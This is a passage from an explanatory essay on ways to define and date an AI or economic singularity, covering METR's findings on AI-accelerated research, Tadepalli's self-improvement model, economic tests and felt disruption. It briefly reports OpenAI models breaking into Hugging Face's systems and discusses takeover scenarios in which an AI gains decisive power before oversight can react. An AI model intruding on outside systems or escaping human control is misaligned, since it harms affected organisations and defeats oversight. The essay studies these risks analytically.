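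Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the central estimate still depends on one evaluator's view of one company.

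A year of data also can't show that the new pace will last. Progress in the public models alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Writers at Scheme, whom Globaia cites, think a one-time jump still fits the data as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the pace stays at its October level, 2027 will bring as much progress as two years at the old rate. In the AI Futures Project's model, a loop would bring four or five years' worth.

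### Strength: a loop that sustains itself

Strength is what separates a jump from a loop. A software intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating even if the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose testing for runaway growth by checking whether improvement rises more than proportionally with capability. Tadepalli tries to explain what would make it do so. He starts from an equation similar to the one behind the hyperbolas:

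dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of AI technology, R is the amount of research under way, and δ sets the overall pace. As in the equation Ord describes, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for new ideas becoming harder to find. Here λ is at most 1 and β is positive.

The model then works out R. A fixed number of human researchers, L, can do every kind of research task, while AI can do only a share of them, α, which Tadepalli calls capability. AI runs on a fixed stock of computing power, Z. Each unit of computing power does an amount of work ν on the tasks AI can perform, which he calls efficiency. The product X = νZ is the size of the AI workforce, expressed in human researchers. Better technology improves both capability and efficiency:

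1 − α = A^(−μ)  and  ν = cA^η

The constant c sets the starting efficiency. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%.

Research needs all its tasks, so a surplus of work on one can't fully replace work on another. If r(i) is the work done on task i, total research is

R = [∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1)), taken over all tasks

The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well tasks substitute for one another. As it approaches 0, the most neglected task determines the total. At higher values, extra work on other tasks makes up for more of the shortfall.

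Research therefore can't exceed L + X, the combined human and AI workforce. It also can't exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), because people have to do the tasks AI can't, however large the AI workforce becomes. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, this second limit is about 6 times the human-only amount of research when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%.

As A grows, the workforce ceiling rises in proportion to A^η and the human bottleneck in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research ends up following the slower of the two. If m is the smaller exponent, R grows like A^m, and putting this back into the first equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λm−β). The growth rate keeps rising only if λm is greater than β, which means that two conditions must both hold:

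r_E = λη/β > 1  and  r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Tadepalli calls r_E the efficiency returns and r_C the capability returns. In this model, they are also the conditions for A to become infinite in finite time, so the software intelligence explosion and the finite-time singularity coincide.

If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI does a huge amount of work on some tasks, but the rest are held up until people can do them. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more and more kinds of task, but the same computing power has to cover all of them, so the number of automated researchers doesn't grow enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

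To estimate the returns, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of each quantity by the growth rate of research staff. Measured in natural logarithms, efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year and staff by 0.86, which gives r_E = 1.07. This means that each doubling of cumulative research has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling must make AI at least twice as efficient.

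Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, assuming AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still required people. He credits 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power. The resulting r_C is 3.45.

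That figure probably depends heavily on the assumptions. If each doubling removed 60% of the remaining human work, four doublings would leave less than 3% of it. At the pace since 2023, four doublings would take about 17 months. By August 2026, AI had fully automated nothing in Anthropic's index, which suggests that the horizon exaggerates how much research AI can do unaided.

Tadepalli's inputs are uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible range of each.

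| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker link, as it was in 80% of the simulations. Researchers also know least about efficiency, and estimates of its growth differ by a factor of more than ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

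The model omits the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even if both conditions held. The model also omits a way an explosion could happen, because it would treat AI becoming better than any human at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency on that task. These omissions have opposite effects, so it isn't clear whether the model overstates or understates the likelihood of an explosion.

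Tom Cunningham and colleagues were more definite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), where they judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for an explosion. Their framework also separates capability from efficiency, but Tadepalli explains that it focuses on measuring how strongly each responds overall. He instead derives the responses from a model of tasks, which requires more assumptions but makes better use of past data.

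### Four readings of the same months

The evidence from August to October 2026 gives a different answer for each threshold.

| Threshold | Evidence | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Level | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Depends on the software around the model |
| Participation | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and fully automated none | By OpenAI's definition of an "intern", yes; for full autonomy, no |
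| Rate | Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast, or 1.7 times as fast from AI alone | Too close to call |
| Strength | Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations | Unknown; Cunningham and colleagues judged not |

These answers are compatible. METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The pace of progress can therefore double while AI's participation is still far from complete. It can also double without a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill helped write both the September paper, which concluded that the loops were too weak for an explosion, and METR's November report, which found that the pace had roughly doubled. Both conclusions are correct if AI doubles the speed of research once and then adds no further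 speed-up.

Strength also differs from the other thresholds because nobody could date when it was crossed, so anyone who says the singularity began this year must mean level, participation or rate. The conditions in Tadepalli's model describe what eventually happens as A grows. They could already hold while AI was doing little research, or fail after AI had become superhuman at most tasks.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

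Thorstad disputes a much larger claim than any of these four. The singularity hypothesis, as he defines it, is that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he objects that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth to continue for so long. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence, and that showing it is possible is not enough.

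He expects good ideas to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies spent enormously more on research. Using AI to do the research would not solve this, because the problems themselves get harder.

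Many defenders of an explosion accept all of this. In Tadepalli's model, the difficulty appears as β, which lowers both returns. The history of chips shows that progress can stay steady while ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows fast enough. In an explosion, AI would provide the extra effort. The disagreement is then about whether the difficulty or the workforce grows faster. An estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency returns suggests that they grow at nearly the same rate.

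Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in a computation can be made faster and the rest can't, the whole computation can become at most ten times faster. The human bottleneck in Tadepalli's model sets the same limit when σ is 0 and AI can do 90% of the tasks. But the limit rises if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks. METR saw no sign of an important bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, although its view had changed several times during the assessment and it had little confidence in the conclusion.

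Physical limits are a related objection. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and new factories cost billions of dollars. A software explosion avoids some of these limits because, by definition, it needs no additional chips. It could still run out of computing power for experiments, a limit that Tadepalli's model omits.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains. This depends partly on the scale used. Gaining 400 rating points in chess multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent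 by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to offer a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and said that none had done so. METR's time horizon, published the following year, is a candidate. It has doubled every four to seven months, but only on a narrow range of tasks and with the help of rapidly growing computing power.

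Thorstad applies similar standards to Chalmers, who argues that more intelligent designers will always produce proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers's example is the mathematician Alan Turing, who differed only a little from an average person in ability but designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed one, so the relevant ability was design, not intelligence. He adds that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns will stay high.

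The evidence from 2026 has the same weakness. METR's report covers one company over about a year, and Thorstad never denied that progress could speed up for a while. Tadepalli's model does not overcome the objection either, because it holds η, μ and β constant however advanced AI becomes, and Thorstad doubts that they would stay constant. With efficiency returns of 1.07, a decline of about 6% would prevent the explosion.

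## A break in economic growth and in work

Those thresholds all concern AI systems and the companies that build them, whereas economists look for the singularity in output, wages and jobs. They define an economic singularity as a sharp, lasting rise in the growth rate of output, caused by machines replacing human labour and thought. Researchers can look for one in national accounts, payrolls and surveys of firms, without asking people how they experience daily life.

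A rise in growth has to last to count as a break, because growth also jumps for ordinary reasons. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* points out that the US economy grew by more than 3.5% in only two of the years between 2002 and 2024. Those years were 2004, when a housing bubble was starting, and 2021, when the country was recovering from the pandemic recession.

### How big a break

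In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) described two million years of world output as three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in farming and every 6.3 years in industry. The last figure is for the industrial mode alone, and *Long-Run Growth Trends*, his 1998 message to a mailing list, had put the doubling time of the actual world economy at 15 years.

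Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Another hundredfold jump would cut the industrial doubling time to about three weeks. Hanson thought such a mode might appear within a century, but he called the evidence for this weak, and two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from. In his 1998 message, he had allowed for a doubling time from one month to four years.

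In an essay from the same period, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he argued that a technology could cause the jump only if it improved almost every form of capital, so that even the world's worst investment project earned a much higher return. An AI that transformed only a few industries would not be enough.

Holden Karnofsky, who funded research on AI risk, drew on the same history to define "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he described Hanson's paper as the main attempt he knew of to work out whether a still faster mode of growth might follow.

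"Comparable" is hard to check, so Ajeya Cotra, then Karnofsky's colleague, put a number on it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, she required world output to grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate and fast enough to double the economy in less than four years. Growth was never this fast during the Industrial Revolution, so the comparison is between how much growth accelerated in each case, not between the growth rates themselves.

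The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite on every date. In the other, output becomes infinite on a particular date, as it does in the hyperbolic models. An example of the first kind is an economy that grows by 2% a year now and whose growth rate doubles every decade, so that it would be growing by 16% a year after 30 years and 32% after 40. In this case too, anyone dating the singularity has to pick a finite threshold, as Cotra did.

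### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, set the threshold for an economic singularity at growth of 20% a year. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he used US statistics to look for early signs of such growth.

Cheap computing alone does not make an economy grow quickly, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. In his model, growth depends on how easily firms can substitute information technology for those other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more of it that it takes a growing share of their spending. The fast-improving input comes to dominate production, and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, computing takes a shrinking share of spending however cheap it gets, and the slow-improving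 inputs determine how fast the economy grows.

Nordhaus's 2017 draft of the paper includes a simulation in which the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year and the elasticity is 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. This explosion of the first kind doesn't require recursive self-improvement, because technology keeps improving at the same 10% rate. Growth accelerates because capital produces more capital with less and less need for labour.

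Wages in the simulation also soar, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. But if machines can completely replace one group of workers, that group's wages fall along with the price of the machines, while everyone else's rise. People's lives could therefore differ greatly under the same growth figures.

The table shows what each test predicts and what Nordhaus found in the draft. The last column gives the status on 1 July 2026 according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which continues three of the tests with official US statistics.

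| Prediction | What Nordhaus measured | His result | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital substitutes easily for labour (elasticity above 1) | Estimates near 1, with no reliable difference from it | Ambiguous | Outside the tracker |
| 2. Productivity growth rises | A peak in the 1950s and 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | No break from recent levels |
| 3. Capital's share of income rises | A rise of almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive | Still rising on its old trend |
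| 4. The capital stock grows ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Negative | Outside the tracker |
| 5. Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | A rise, strongest in intellectual property | Positive | Still rising; equipment back at its level of the early 2000s |
| 6. Productivity gains that statisticians miss appear outside the technology industry | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative | Outside the tracker |

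With his sixth test, Nordhaus answered an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. He agreed that the statistics understate some gains, such as those from mobile phones. But if firms were getting much better technology than the statistics show, productivity should have accelerated in the industries that use it, and it had not.

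He extended the trends in the two positive tests to see how far away the singularity might be. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At its recent pace, the share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information technology would take more than a century to reach 80% of the capital stock. These dates assume that the trends continue in a straight line, but the process is supposed to accelerate, so they show only that the slow trends of the time were far from the threshold.

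The published article still concluded that the singularity was not near. Its introduction, reprinted in Climateer Invest's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls this conclusion tentative and presents the tests as an early warning. In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counted four of the six predictions as rejected because the best estimates had the opposite sign. Readers discussing the paper under *Are we approaching the singularity?* were less impressed, and one objected that it relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model.

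Stanford left out the fourth test because the ratio of capital to output could move in either direction. It may rise if firms pile up machines before output responds, but once machines can do most of the work, each one should produce more and the ratio should fall. In the final stage of Nordhaus's own model, output per unit of capital rises without limit, so the ratio falls there too. A falling ratio is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than his "negative" implies.

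Stanford added indicators, bringing the total to 12. It rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. The neutral ones include output growth and both of its productivity measures. Overall, it concluded that there was no decisive evidence.

The two strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, are less impressive than the label suggests. The lab rates an indicator by simulating its path after 2019 as if its trend had stopped in 2010, then checking whether the actual figure is unusually high by comparison. An indicator can therefore earn a strong rating just by continuing a rise that began before modern AI. According to the lab's notes, both indicators are continuing their historical upward trends.

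Interest rates, one of the four mild signs, are the indicator most likely to move early. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher returns before the growth arrives. In July the 10-year rate after inflation was elevated but within its historical range.

### Weak links

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Chad Jones on the puzzle behind these results. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, and US growth has stayed near 2% a year over that period.

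*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) explains this with "weak links", slow tasks that limit the output of a whole economy, much as the human bottleneck limits research in Tadepalli's model.

Suppose a person spends an hour on the analysis for a report and then an hour checking it. A machine takes over the analysis and doubles its speed every year, while the checking still takes the person an hour. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

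| Year | Speed of analysis | Hours per report | Reports produced (year 0 = 1) | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.13 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.03 | 1.94 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.001 | 2.00 | 0.1% |

After ten years the machine is more than a thousand times faster, but output has only doubled. Analysis has gone from half of the working time to almost none. Something similar has happened to software, which makes up about 2% of US output. If people still had to do everything else, even an infinite amount of software would make the country only about 2% richer.

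But suppose a machine takes over the checking as well after year 5, and its speed doubles every year. Output then doubles every year too. Weak links can hold growth down for a long time without preventing an explosion, if machines eventually take over nearly all the tasks. This limits what Nordhaus's first test can show, because growth can still explode when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as they are in this example, if machines learn to do each of them.

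Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, reports their estimate that automation has accounted for around half of economic growth. On a given task, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so the economy gains whenever a task passes from people to faster-improving machines.

The dispute is about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper's projections that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. A 4% gain by 2040 adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. The paper also has a much faster scenario, in which machines improve at everything as quickly as computer chips have. Bayesian Investor (2026),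 in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, notes that growth in this scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, but still considers it too slow. He expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come earlier than the economists allow for.

Weak links explain much of the record since the 1970s, when computers took over some tasks and left the rest to people. The record is less useful for predicting how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, and the speed assumed accounts for most of the difference between 4% and an explosion. Jones does not claim that the past settles the question. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains, but in the journal version he calls an acceleration "distinctly possible".

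### Jobs and adoption

A break in work could appear before a break in growth, because an employer can replace a worker with software without producing more. The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records up to June 2026 to compare occupations where AI could do much of the work with those where it could do little.

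They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since it was first reported in August 2025.

The 19% figure is a gap between the changes in employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. It would mean that employment in the exposed occupations had fallen by 19% if employment in the less exposed ones had not changed, but by 11% if it had risen by 10%. Firms can also create a gap by hiring fewer people, without dismissing anyone.

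Google economists attributed the decline to interest rates rather than AI, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues had tried to account for this in the November 2025 version of their paper by controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm, and they still found a relative decline of 16%. The result also held when they excluded technology companies and jobs that can be done from home, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it.

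These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is only a slump in technology hiring. They do not fully rule out the interest-rate explanation, because expensive borrowing might lead a firm to cut junior office jobs before others, and a control for the firm as a whole would not capture that. The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause. SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until November of that year, when interest rates had already been rising for months.

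Most such studies also can't show whether a firm that stopped hiring had started using AI, because they score each occupation's exposure to AI rather than each employer's use of it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes how researchers combine these scores with employment data.

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. Later that year the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the share nearly doubled. That jump reflects the new wording rather than a sudden change in firms' behaviour, so only figures from the same question show a trend. The bureau also counts a firm as a user whether one employee drafts letters with AI or AI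 software runs half its operations.

By these measures, work had changed for one group of young people by mid-2026, but economic growth had not. That change is a possible first sign of the singularity for economists who define it by employment rather than total output, though it has more than one plausible cause. Total output showed no sign yet.

### Whether output is the right thing to watch

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, thinks accelerating growth is the wrong sign to wait for. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he objects to Cotra's definition and to a similar one from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years before it starts to double within one. In such a takeoff, people would see several years of growth at about 19% a year before the most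 dramatic stage.

Kokotajlo cares most about what he calls the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it by much. He thinks this day could come well before or well after economic growth accelerates, and that before is more likely. Companies and their customers need years to put a new technology to work, but an AI system might gain decisive power while only a few people were using it. In that case, anyone relying on economic output as a warning would get it too late.

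Jones supports part of this argument. He thinks that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to a single link can break the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at writing software might add little to total output, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The evidence from 2026 also fits the first step of Kokotajlo's argument. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Stanford's indicators for output and productivity remained neutral. AI development can evidently speed up a great deal without any visible effect on growth. The same evidence doesn't bear on whether it can also pass the point of no return before any effect on growth becomes visible.

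The point of no return is also a seriously flawed measure, because to date it an observer would have to know what people could still have achieved if they had tried. People who disagree about how to reduce the risk will disagree about that too. Output figures come late, but statistical offices publish them every quarter and revise them in public. The point of no return explains why an early warning is desirable, but it is less useful for providing one.

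Some of Kokotajlo's objection also depends on measuring the whole world's output. When a reader pointed this out in a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure, since growth should accelerate there first, but thought most of his points would still hold. Measuring one country's output does not help if the danger comes from a single laboratory.

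Total output also has a problem unrelated to timing. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell explains that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians calculate it by weighting goods by their prices, and they have no past price for a good that did not exist. If AI mainly produced new kinds of goods, the official growth rate might be a poor measure of how much had changed.

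The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same delay. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organizations adopt it. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, illustrates their three stages of technological change with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. So far, most advances have been inventions. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds a fourth stage, in which people adapt how they work to the new tools, and stresses the large gap between a capable model and a useful product.

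On this view, the neutral growth figures of 2026 are to be expected, and a capability threshold is a poor guide to when most people's lives will change. The slow response of growth to fifty years of faster computers supports this view. The evidence on young workers is harder to interpret. If AI is the cause, it affected who got hired while many firms were not yet using it, although a few large, early-adopting employers could be enough to produce such a gap.

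Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where the same company develops and uses the AI. Anthropic does not have to persuade a cautious customer before it uses Claude for its own research, and the share of that research led by Claude grew quickly in 2026. If AI research is the only activity that matters for an intelligence explosion, slow adoption by law firms and hospitals will not hold the explosion back. Slow adoption would still delay most of the effects on economic output, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and so lengthen the period in which Kokotajlo thinks control could be lost without any sign in the growth figures.

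Misuse and accidents do not depend on adoption either. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use them. The incident was far from a point of no return, but the models affected an outside organization without going through any of the stages that slow the adoption of a new product.

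## Disruption as the people living through it feel it

Defining the singularity by felt disruption means relying on what people report about their own lives instead of output and employment figures, which can stay flat while some people's lives change completely, and can jump while most people notice little. By this definition, the singularity has begun once enough people report a large enough upheaval from accelerating technology, whatever the machines can do by then. Applying the definition requires numbers for "enough" and "large enough", which the writers who popularized the idea did not supply.

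### Future shock

In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler predicted that before the century ended, millions of "ordinary, psychologically normal people" in rich countries would find it painful to keep up with change. He based the idea on culture shock, the confusion travellers feel where yes may mean no and a "fixed price" is negotiable. Future shock is the same confusion felt at home, when a new culture settles on top of the old one. Toffler expected it to be much worse because its victims cannot return to the culture they knew, whereas travellers know they can go home.

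Kirkus Reviews, in its 1970 review of Toffler's *Future Shock*, gave the cause of future shock as "too much change in too short a time". "Too much" has to mean more than people can adapt to, so future shock depends on how fast people adjust as well as on how fast things change. Toffler acknowledged that some people thrive on change, so the same decade could delight them and overwhelm their neighbours.

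The critic Ted Gioia argued in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* (2023) that the opposite of future shock had happened. He wrote that technology had numbed people because companies design their feeds to deliver almost the same things each day. He also thought Toffler had looked for upheaval in the wrong place, because the upheaval of the 1960s came from the sexual revolution, protest and the rejection of inherited values, and had little to do with space flight or computers.

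A reader replied below the essay that people in shock, after a car crash for example, feel numb. If that is right, the people worst affected might report the least. Toffler treated future shock as an illness, and a doctor can diagnose an illness in a patient who denies having it. Felt disruption is narrower and easier to check because it covers only what people report, but it leaves out anyone too numb to complain. As Gioia's point about the 1960s suggests, a society in upheaval may also be reacting to something other than technology. A survey therefore has to ask people what changed their lives as well as how much, and they may be wrong about the cause.

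### Four settings

To apply the definition, someone has to choose four settings:

- **Whose experience:** which people count, and how many of them must report an upheaval.
- **Baseline:** the earlier state of life against which they judge how much has changed.
- **Size:** how large the change must be.
- **Duration:** how long the upheaval must last.

Toffler had in mind citizens of rich countries whose surroundings had changed so much from the culture they grew up in that they could no longer deal with them rationally, and who had no prospect of going back. He did not say how to measure any of this.

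Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 adults how much technology has changed their lives, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (beyond recognition). It asks them to compare their lives with ten years ago and then with last year. A year later it asks the same people the first question again, with the same starting year. The firm will announce a singularity if more than half give a score of at least 5. The figures below are invented.

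| Setting changed | What the firm counts | Share | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All adults scoring at least 5 against ten years ago | 56% | Yes |
| Whose experience | Retired people only | 36% | No |
| Baseline | Scores against last year | 18% | No |
| Size | Scores of at least 8 | 21% | No |
| Duration | Scores of at least 5 in both years | 43% | No |

Each lower row changes one setting and reverses the verdict. Changing two settings at once can restore the first verdict. If 100 of the adults are junior office workers and 61 of them score at least 5 against last year, a singularity is under way for that group, even though only 18% of all adults score that high.

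Choosing whom to count is partly a moral decision. If a tenth of adults suffer ruinous losses, an average over all adults shows only a minor change. But if a group of any size counts, the closure of a town's main factory could qualify as a singularity. A minimum group size, such as a tenth of the workforce, would be a reasonable compromise, though the idea of a singularity doesn't determine the figure.

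The size of a disruption is hard to measure because the scale has no natural unit, so one person's 5 may be another's 8. The firm could instead ask about events, such as leaving an occupation or giving up a plan to have children. The answers would be easier to compare, but they would miss major changes in expectations that people had not yet acted on.

The duration setting is meant to distinguish a lasting break from a single bad year. In the invented survey, 13% of adults gave a high score the first time and a lower one the second. Some of them may have found new jobs and gone back to their old lives. Others may still be living with the change but have stopped noticing it, as Altman expects people to do. Under a strict reading of felt disruption, both groups count the same, although only the first group's disruption has ended.

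### A visitor and a resident

The baseline can matter enormously. In a popular thought experiment from *The AI Revolution*, the blogger Tim Urban (2015) imagined bringing a man from 1750 to the present. In the version Gizmodo republished, the man sees cars, hears a performance from fifty years earlier and chats face to face with someone across the country. Urban thinks the shock might kill him, and calls the amount of progress needed to do this a Die Progress Unit.

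He then repeats the experiment further back. A man from 1500 would be impressed by 1750 but would survive. To find someone who would die from seeing 1750, the time traveller would have to go back to about 12,000 BC, before farming. To find someone who would die from seeing 12,000 BC, he would have to go back more than 100,000 years further, before fire and language. By Urban's figures, the unit has shrunk from over 100,000 years to about 12,000, and then to a couple of hundred.

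Urban offered the unit "tongue-in-cheek but not entirely", according to Knowledge at Wharton's report on a talk that used George Washington as the visitor. The unit gives the change a size, though an extreme one. But nobody can run the experiment, and the spans depend on what Urban finds easy to imagine. Of a trip from 1500 to 1750, he told the audience, "I have a hard time thinking da Vinci would die."

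The visitor meets all the change at once, whereas residents live through it year by year. If progress from 1750 to 2015 had been even, residents would have seen about 0.4% of a unit each year. Urban, following Kurzweil, suggests that the next unit might take only a couple of decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is 5% of a unit a year, about 13 times as much as before but still only a twentieth of the change that would fatally shock the visitor.

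Only someone who slept from 2015 to 2030 would meet fifteen years of change all at once. Urban overlooks this when he writes that "we" may be as amazed by 2030 as the man from 1750 was by 2015.

Steady exponential growth makes the contrast sharper. Suppose that technology doubles in power every five years and that people notice proportional changes. After 50 years, a visitor from the start of that period finds it 1,024 times as powerful. A resident who compares each year with the last finds an improvement of about 15% every year. Residents would report growing disruption only if the doubling time fell. Even then the feeling might fade, because, as Urban himself observes, people take the pace of the recent past to be normal, and they would notice only a departure from that pace.

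Other famous statistics about acceleration also compare eras. Toffler divides the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each and notes that people spent 650 of them in caves. This shows how unusual modern life is for the species, but nobody has lived through more than one of the 800. He also quotes the economist Kenneth Boulding, who said that the world had changed as much since he was born as it had between Julius Caesar's time and his birth. Only an old person has lived through as much change as Boulding describes.

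Ordinary people deciding whether to retrain or move house mostly compare the present with last year. A forecaster who predicts their reactions from the length of a Die Progress Unit will expect far more alarm than they report. A calm population doesn't show that progress is slow, since the residents in the exponential example would stay calm through a thousandfold change.

### An explosion that nobody notices

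Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considered observers whose baseline moves so perfectly with them that they can't detect any change at all. Hutter, an AI researcher then at the Australian National University, imagined a society of software minds living in a virtual world that runs on ever faster computers. He calls these minds insiders and ordinary humans outsiders. His argument has four premises, the last of which he leaves unstated:

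1. Outsiders can follow the process only for a while. Insiders soon live too fast for anyone to watch. Outsiders can replay recordings in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind until their equipment can't keep up. Insiders could slow down to talk to them, but a human brain can take in only so much.
2. Outsiders can't keep up by adding computers to their brains. If they add enough, the artificial part does nearly all the thinking and they have become insiders.
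3. Insiders notice nothing if the extra computing power speeds up their minds and their surroundings equally. If they had a window on the outside world, they would merely see it slow down.
4. Everyone is either an insider or an outsider.

An intelligence explosion could therefore occur without anyone experiencing it as one. Hutter asks whether it would then have happened at all, and compares it to a tree falling in a forest with nobody there to hear it.

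In Solomonoff's model, AI researchers run on the chips they improve. Outsiders see a finite-time singularity after four years. But the researchers speed up along with the chips, so each doubling of speed takes two years of their own time, and they see ordinary exponential growth with no end.

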